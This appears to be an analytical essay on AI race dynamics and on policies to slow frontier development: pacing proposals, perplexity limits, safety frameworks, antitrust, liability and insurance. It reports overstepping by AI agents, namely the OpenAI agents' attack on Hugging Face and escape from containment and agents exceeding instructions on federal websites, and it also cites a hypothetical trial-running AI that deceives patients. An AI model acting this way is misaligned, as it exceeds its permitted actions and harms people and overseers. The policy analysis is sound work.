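Competition played a part in this case too, because Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. The chief executive at the time, James McNerney, stepped down in 2015, two years before the aircraft carried its first passengers. Muilenburg, who was in charge during the crashes and lost his job, had therefore not been chief executive when Boeing decided to hurry. He also kept the job for nine months after the second crash and left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. By then regulators had grounded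 the aircraft worldwide, which cost Boeing billions of dollars, and the board may have been reacting to that as much as to the deaths.

Some executives have left after their companies fell behind in AI. Pat Gelsinger left as Intel's chief executive in December 2024, after the board lost confidence in a slow and expensive recovery plan. Intel had missed most of the boom in AI chips, but had also been losing ground in manufacturing for years. In December 2025, Apple announced that John Giannandrea, its head of AI, would step down and later retire. Apple had postponed a promised AI version of Siri earlier that year, but did not give the delay as the reason for his departure. Neither executive had held back a competitive product to make it safer, so these departures show that falling behind is bad for a career, but not that boards punish caution.

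### What executives say they fear

On a call with investors in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He said that if Alphabet built more data centres than it needed for AI, it could use them for something else. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

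These remarks are good evidence that the heads of two of the largest AI companies fear losing the race more than wasting money, but they don't show how either executive would compare losing with a catastrophe. Money wasted on data centres is a private loss, borne by Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders, so even a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused could agree with both statements.

Zuckerberg's remark also counts against blame as the main explanation. He controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him. If executives hurried because they feared dismissal, he should be among those in the industry who hurry least. Ambition and fear for the company explain his position better. Pichai, who does not control Alphabet in this way, said much the same thing.

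### Do voters want AI to go faster?

Politicians who hurry because they fear voters may be misreading them here as well. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms from AI. Voters thought these harms more likely and more serious than experts did, and a larger share of them wanted development to slow down. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts would leave that to technology companies.

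The sample of voters was small, and the experts were the few who replied out of 8,000 people the researchers emailed. But in a larger Gallup survey in 2025, US adults chose directly between speed and safety. About 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

A politician could still have good reason to worry. People can prefer slower development without caring enough to change their vote, just as voters in Healy and Malhotra's study did not reward presidents for preparing for disasters. Voters who want safety rules today might also be furious with the president who imposed them if China announced a decisive breakthrough next year.

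### Who uses the fear of losing to China?

Well-funded groups already threaten to blame politicians for losing to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces warnings about falling behind China through almost a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an enormous project to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

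Companies that sell to the armed forces have made the same argument. Palantir and Scale AI both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war".

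Others have used it to fight safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would help China gain the lead.

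This money makes it risky for a politician to support safety rules, even if most voters want caution. A candidate who votes for a safety rule may face months of advertisements accusing them of surrendering to China, and the voters who agree with the rule may never hear about it. Senator Bernie Sanders has already met this kind of attack for suggesting cooperation. When he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules on AI, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

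People have used the same fear to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it to justify stopping exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic supports. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. If both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them can count as winning, a politician can present almost any policy as an attempt to win, though this is hard to do with slowing down.

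Some who use the argument believe it, and Transformer accepts that some of their concerns are legitimate. It mainly objects that China's government has other priorities. China's most detailed national plan for AI concentrates on spreading the technology through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. Transformer discloses that its main funder supported two of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's approach.

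*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri thinks this belief survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. It can also spread between rival countries. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the US government's AI plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", had made it much harder for people in China to argue for safeguards.

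But the threat of blame does not always work. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without one. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senators had many reasons, including protecting children and states' rights, but nearly all of them were willing to risk being blamed for losing to China. Voting together made that risk smaller. SB 1047, by contrast, passed California's legislature but was vetoed by the governor. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, whatever they were used for.

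### Is the blame as uneven as leaders fear?

In none of these studies did the same people judge both a leader who lost an AI race and a leader who contributed to an AI catastrophe, so there is no basis for saying that the real figures are close to 80 and 20 percent. There is stronger evidence that politicians overestimate the blame they would face for caution. State legislators underestimate support for preparedness, and lobbyists remind members of Congress daily of the danger of losing the race but not of a catastrophe.

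Leaders could even be punished more for catastrophes than for defeats. Suppose that losing the race adds 27 percent to a chief executive's risk of dismissal, the upper figure from five bad years. Suppose also that in half of all AI catastrophes, investigators can trace the cause to one company, as they did with the 737 MAX. If boards dismiss the chief executive in 90 percent of those cases, and nobody loses a job over the rest, a catastrophe would lead to dismissal 45 percent of the time.

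Even so, the chief executive in the earlier example would be less likely to be dismissed if they hurried. Slowing down made defeat 10 percentage points more likely and catastrophe 1 point less likely, so it would add 2.7 points to the risk of dismissal through defeat and remove only 0.45 through catastrophe. The incentive to hurry is less than a third as strong as it was in the original example.

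## Would AI companies slow down together but not alone?

In the 2025 forum debate about whether AI companies are trapped in a race, Matthew Barnett argued that trapped companies would lobby for a joint slowdown, and that AI companies weren't doing so. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly asked for one. But no rule limited the speed of AI development, and both companies were still releasing stronger models.

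A company trapped in a race would support a limit that also binds its rivals, but would refuse to stop while they carry on. A company that thinks the present pace is about right would have no reason to want the limit, and one that thinks the pace is too fast but feels no pressure from rivals would slow down on its own. The best evidence of a mismatch between private and shared costs is therefore a company's willingness to slow down with others but not alone.

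### From silence to lobbying

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's in-house institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (discussed in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Anthropic's offer applied only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms, and if each could check that the others had stopped. Nobody has yet built a system for checking this, so Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the offer.

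In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from holding back. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

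In the petition text quoted by Fortune (2026), the signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This is a smaller request than the petition's name suggests, and it is easier to agree on developing such tools than on when to use them.

Both companies also lobbied for new laws. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and government power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic had previously supported state laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, but it now promised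 substantial money to support a law that could keep its own products off the market.

Such a law would bind every large developer, as Barnett's test requires. But it would stop only particular dangerous models, so a company whose models kept passing the tests could develop them as fast as it liked.

### What Amodei offered to do alone

Amodei went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. One of his two reasons was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei thought this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

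He had not supported a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. Models then could not act on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

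The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

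Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did. It would not slow down until others did too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

A company trapped in the race would accept evaluators but not slow down alone. Evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing things, but they don't give a competitor the market. As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, they could also make a later agreement easier to keep, because rivals would learn sooner if a company sped up in secret. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would also start with evaluators, because that is the easiest step.

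Amodei's rivals responded within a day. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports that Altman promised to bring in independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed working through. None of these replies included a promise to slow down. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman also stressed that pacing did not mean stopping and warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

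Nine days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. But the first main goal it listed for the company involved building an automated AI researcher, which Amodei had given as his first reason for slowing down. OpenAI wants to use that system to work on alignment and to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

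### What would the limit measure?

A common limit requires something to measure, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

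In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30, Altman and Brockman built on this proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

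They argued that shared rules were needed to keep careful laboratories from falling behind. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Those are the parts that would require someone to give something up. Brockman had also helped to launch Leading the Future, the fund that backs candidates who favour the industry, so not all of his lobbying has been for restraint.

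Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and writing good code, which can make it far more capable without lowering its loss.

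The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Even honest companies would shift their effort into reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He wanted to track not only loss but also how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

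These objections have support outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress by comparing freely downloadable models with the same perplexity but different release dates. At a fixed perplexity, models improved about half as fast as the best freely downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, two years under a fixed limit would still produce roughly a year of normal progress. Progress could be faster because companies would put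 more work into whatever the limit didn't restrict.

That would still be a substantial slowdown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other plans, and that it could be part of a better plan.

The exchange of data may matter more for Barnett's test than the argument about how to use it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own curve, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Companies that would cooperate if others did might start this way, with each giving up a little secrecy, but a company loses much less by giving up a secret than by giving up a month of progress.

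### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI has paused training alone twice, first in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face and again in late September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the second pause came just after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

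These pauses show that a racing company will sometimes stop alone, which is consistent with the theory that it ignores danger to other people but not to itself. Much of the danger here fell on OpenAI, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a laboratory that waits a month while its rivals carry on loses about 2.75 percent of its value. It would still pause if doing so lowered its own risk of ruin by more than about 2.75 percentage points. A short stop to repair a known fault could easily reduce that risk enough to justify the loss, while a year's delay to study dangers that nobody has yet seen probably would not.

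Otherwise, Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slower race did not visibly slow development. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, two months after Amodei's essay. That month, OpenAI published scores showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to a model it had not released. Neither company broke a promise by continuing, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training.

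The companies had a good opportunity to agree on a speed limit on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and the accord brought the main American rivals together with the president. It included voluntary controls, audits and board oversight, but no limit on speed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

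This doesn't show that the companies opposed a limit, because they could not have got one from Trump that week. Only days earlier, he had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and he meant to keep it that way. Altman has since suggested that the companies could discuss perplexity as part of the standards work they promised in the accord.

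The weak terms of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies and six countries signed on November 9, are harder to excuse in this way, because the Trump administration was not a party to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Still, a common limit would not have covered Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, so for the companies that signed, accepting one would have been close to stopping alone.

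### What the safety policies say about rivals

The companies' written safety policies may be better evidence than speeches, which are easy to make. They set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous, and in several of them the company's response depends on what competitors do.

| Company and policy | What it provides for if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
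| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Google's adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Meta promises to stop work on a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, if it cannot reduce the risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do |

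OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before lowering its safeguards, it must confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. If every developer kept to that last condition, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another, because two companies cannot each be stricter than the other. But OpenAI alone would decide whether it had met the conditions.

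Meta's policy has a similar effect through a different mechanism. Once another company has released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model is no longer the only way to cause the catastrophe, so the case for stopping is weaker.

Anthropic's policy changed the most. In 2023 the company promised to pause whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In 2024 it added that it might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass the same level of danger without adequate protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. In 2026 it gave up the promise to pause alone, reasoning that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Four months later it offered to pause if others did.

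The 2024 clause follows the reasoning that Shulman attributed to a racer, who counts only the danger it adds to what its competitors are already doing. This doesn't show that Anthropic cared only about itself, because a perfectly selfless company might also carry on if its own restraint would achieve very little. Unlike a self-interested one, though, a selfless company would count every death its own model added, wherever it happened.

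The clauses are useful evidence because they are hard to explain as publicity. A company that only wanted to look safe would promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, without exceptions. Most of the clauses also predate the incidents of summer 2026, so the companies were already thinking about how much they could lose by being careful alone.

### Would an agreement be legal?

Companies that wanted to slow down together might avoid an agreement for fear of breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

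A court willing to hear the companies' reasons might still reject them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages, and state governments could sue it even if the federal government did not.

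The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme for stopping work together and describe four versions of it. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until they know how to make them safe.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
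|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual agreement | It promised the other developers | High |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor requires it | In between |
| Law | The government requires it | Largely gone |

Notification, checking and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Legal risk is low only if any company can abandon the pause, or if the pause is of a kind that only a government can create.

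This could explain the form of the perplexity proposal. Kaplan describes it as a measure that laboratories could use individually, each adopting common limits. If each company chose its own limit, it would have a better legal defence but could not hold its rivals to theirs. It is only a guess that OpenAI's lawyers had this in mind.

Competition law cannot explain everything the companies have failed to do. They can ask Congress for a mandatory limit on the pace of AI development without agreeing on anything among themselves, and obeying that limit would not be collusion. The testing law that Anthropic proposed in June was a step in that direction, but it did not cap the pace of development.

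### Other reasons to ask for a slower race

Each of these events has more than one possible explanation.

| What happened | Does the mismatch predict it? | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for a joint slowdown in 2026 | Yes, if companies had come to see enough danger | Incumbents wanting less competition, publicity |
| Anthropic promised only evaluators without waiting for others | Yes | Publicity |
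| Safety policies that loosen if rivals are careless | Yes | A selfless belief that stopping alone achieves little |
| OpenAI paused alone | Only where the danger to itself was large | Changed beliefs |
| No agreement on speed | Yes, unless rivals can check on each other | Competition law, Trump's opposition |
| Continued releases | Yes | A belief that the pace is right |

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the companies' leaders changed their beliefs. Amodei says that events changed his mind, and Axios reports that the Hugging Face attack rattled Altman, who later said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development. But a change of belief cannot by itself explain why a company would slow down only if others did too, because a company with no reason to fear its rivals could act on its new belief at once.

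The two explanations work better together. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company whose estimate of the danger rose from 3 to 10 percent a year would switch from preferring a race to asking for a joint slowdown, but would still refuse to slow down first. This also weakens Barnett's 2025 point. The companies may have been silent then because they thought the danger was low, not because competition had no effect on them.

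The possibility that the companies simply want less competition is harder to rule out. Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on a race that decides only which of them gets a fixed prize. If both halve their spending, each saves $20 billion a year and has the same chance of winning as before. They would want that agreement even if AI were perfectly safe. A limit on capability could also protect the companies closest to it from newcomers, who could not overtake them. Felstead warns that any legal exception for safety must be narrow, or companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

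Companies forming a cartel, however, would have little reason to want some of what Amodei proposed, such as giving outsiders employee-like access to their offices or letting a government block their products. A cartel would also appeal most to the leading companies, since a newcomer with a real chance of catching up would lose from it. Support from laggards would therefore be better evidence of a shared fear than support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk's three words are weak evidence of such support, and Meta's absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence against it.

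Publicity probably played some part as well. An Anthropic researcher resigned on September 9, saying that the company was acting irresponsibly, and Amodei published his essay three days later. Both companies had reason to reassure their staff, since so many employees were signing petitions. Investors are a less likely audience. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public six weeks after the essay, and a call to slow down its most profitable work is unlikely to attract buyers. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market's value depends on hopes for AI.

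Companies' responses to a proposed binding limit would be better evidence for choosing between these explanations than any of their statements so far. If Congress considered a cap that held back the frontrunners as much as everyone else, and inspectors enforced it, a company that wanted only good publicity would find reasons to object to the details. Companies hoping to form a cartel would ask for exemptions or for rules that fell mainly on newcomers. A company trapped by competition would accept the cap even if it had to stop a model it had already paid to train.

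## How could racers be made to bear more of the cost?

In the two-firm example, cutting safety wins each firm an extra $50 billion of prize money on average and adds about $10 billion to its expected losses from a catastrophe. A government could change either figure. Lawsuits, compulsory insurance or a charge on risk would make a firm bear more of the harm it might cause, and sharing the prize would reduce what it gains by hurrying.

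Cutting safety gives a firm a net gain of just under $40 billion, whatever its rival does. If each firm had to pay $40 billion in advance for every percentage point of risk it added, both would be careful. They would also be careful without a charge if the winner's advantage were below $100 billion instead of $500 billion. A government could combine the two measures, because reducing the winner's advantage also reduces the charge needed.

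| Value of the winner and the loser | Winner's advantage | Charge per added percentage point that makes both firms careful |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 billion and $500 billion | $1,000 billion | $89 billion |
| $1,250 billion and $750 billion | $500 billion | $40 billion |
| $1,125 billion and $875 billion | $250 billion | $15 billion |
| $1,045 billion and $955 billion | $90 billion | None |

A $40 billion charge is much smaller than the $11 trillion that one percentage point of risk costs the world on average, but the main difficulty is collecting the charge.

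### What can a court take from a developer?

The oldest way to make companies pay for harm is to let victims sue. In most American accident cases, the victim must prove that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge that partly by what is normal in the industry, so if every developer cuts its testing, courts may come to accept the reduced testing as reasonable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants this rule for catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI systems, because victims can't prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence.

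Both rules work only while the company can pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, with Covid, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. A firm worth $1 trillion might be able to pay for Katrina's damage, if its share price held, but could pay for only a sixteenth of the cost of Covid. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care, because others bear the rest of the loss.

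Suppose a firm's shortcut adds a 1 percent risk of an accident that does $16 trillion in harm but leaves the courts working. The expected harm is $160 billion. But a court can take no more than the whole firm, so the firm counts only 1 percent of its own value, about $10 billion. It already counted that much in the original example, where the catastrophe destroyed it without any lawsuit, and it still cut safety. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages.

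### Damages for a near miss

If a smaller accident exposes the danger before a catastrophe happens, a court could make the developer pay for having risked the catastrophe. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes doing this through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some, who fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system showed its faults this way and not in a worse one. In words, Weil's formula for each victim is

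punitive damages = expected harm too large to compensate × victim's share of the expected ordinary harm × relevance of the injury

The relevance term measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have reduced the chance of a catastrophe, compared with the average for all the injuries. Without it, a company could escape the damages by preventing embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

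Suppose releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. A patient who suffered a fifth of the expected ordinary harm would receive $16 billion if the injury were of average relevance, or $8 billion if it were half as relevant.

Weil's formula is far from current American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Under Weil's formula, they would be 8,000 times the compensation if the patient's injuries cost $2 million.

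Near-miss damages also work only if enough careless firms have near misses that can be proved. To be deterred in the two-firm example, the firm must expect to pay about $40 billion on average for its shortcut. If one careless firm in ten had a provable near miss, damages of $400 billion would be enough. If fewer than about one in 25 did, even taking the whole firm would not deter it. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the method fails for dangers that give no warning.

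### Making every developer pay for one developer's accident

Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other leading developers should cover the excess. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as the computing power it used, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already have a similar system for insurance, in which companies help pay the customers of competitors that fail.

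Victims would receive more of the money, although two trillion-dollar firms together could still pay only an eighth of $16 trillion. Friedman also expects developers to police each other. The earlier example can test this, with each careless firm running a 1 percent risk of a $16 trillion accident. If each firm pays only for its own accidents, two careless firms are worth $990 billion each, which is $10 billion less than if both were careful. If each also has to pay for its rival's accidents, they are worth $980.1 billion each, or $19.9 billion less than if both were careful.

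Sharing liability therefore doubles what the firms would gain from agreeing to be careful, and gives each a reason to inspect the other. Shared liability alone doesn't make either firm careful, because each still faces the prisoner's dilemma of the original example. The proposal works only if the firms reach an agreement they can enforce, which is why Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

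A developer may be less careful if its rivals help to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman would mostly avoid this by making the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others contribute. But bankrupting a firm that was close to a breakthrough in safety might do more harm than good, so the other firms could instead lend it the money.

The United States has shared liability for nuclear accidents in this way for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large nuclear power site carries private insurance, which has been $500 million since 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. These contributions would total at most around $16 billion, a thousandth of what Covid cost the country. The Act also limits the owners' liability, so they owe nothing beyond that.

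Reactor owners police each other through an institute they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect members' plants. But at that time an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another owner's accident, so fear for the industry's reputation probably motivated them more than the shared liability.

### When does compulsory insurance reduce risk?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require AI developers to insure against the harm they may do to others, as American states require of drivers. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money when it pays claims, and one that overestimates the risk loses the customer.

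The main alternative is to have developers hire licensed auditors. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose debt they graded. An auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient. The same objection applies to the outside auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord.

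Compulsory insurance could make a small company bear much more of the cost of the risks it takes. Suppose a start-up worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of a $100 billion accident. Without insurance, it can lose at most its own $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it has to insure the full amount, the premium will be at least $1 billion, ten times as much.

A trillion-dollar firm could already pay $100 billion, so the same policy would add little to its caution and might even reduce it. For the premium to rise by $40 billion with each percentage point of risk, the policy would have to cover $4 trillion, which is 40 times the yearly payout limit of the US terrorism insurance scheme, in which the government shares the losses. Weil agrees that no private insurer could cover the worst catastrophes and that premiums would not reflect them.

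Weil answers that the same precautions often prevent both large and small accidents. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident involved weakened safeguards and an escape from a contained environment, and such failures could also lead to much greater harm. An insurer can charge more for these failures or make cover conditional on fixing them, and a new training run could require a fresh assessment. If developers legally needed cover to train a model, an insurer could stop them by refusing it, which the audits in Gan's model could not do.

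Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is less confident that insurers will use this power well. Insurance always gives customers some reason to take less care, because somebody else pays for the harm. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and price rises more than offset this. Trout finds cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

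According to Trout, insurance is most likely to help with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers give companies little reason to prevent them. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers, that covers only the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. No developer could meet the insurance requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

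Weil relies on competition to keep insurance prices in line with risk, and that seems right for common accidents. For rare ones, I find Trout's plan more convincing. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, an insurer that ignores it when setting prices will probably make money for decades and take customers from insurers that account for it.

### Charging for risk in advance

Charging developers for the risk in advance would work even if a catastrophe left no courts to make them pay afterward. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes such a charge for research on dangerous viruses. Experts or insurers would estimate the chance that an experiment starts a pandemic and set a price for that risk, which the funding agency would add to the cost of the project. For example, an experiment with a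 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would cost an extra $100 million. Scientists could then judge whether the work was still worth doing.

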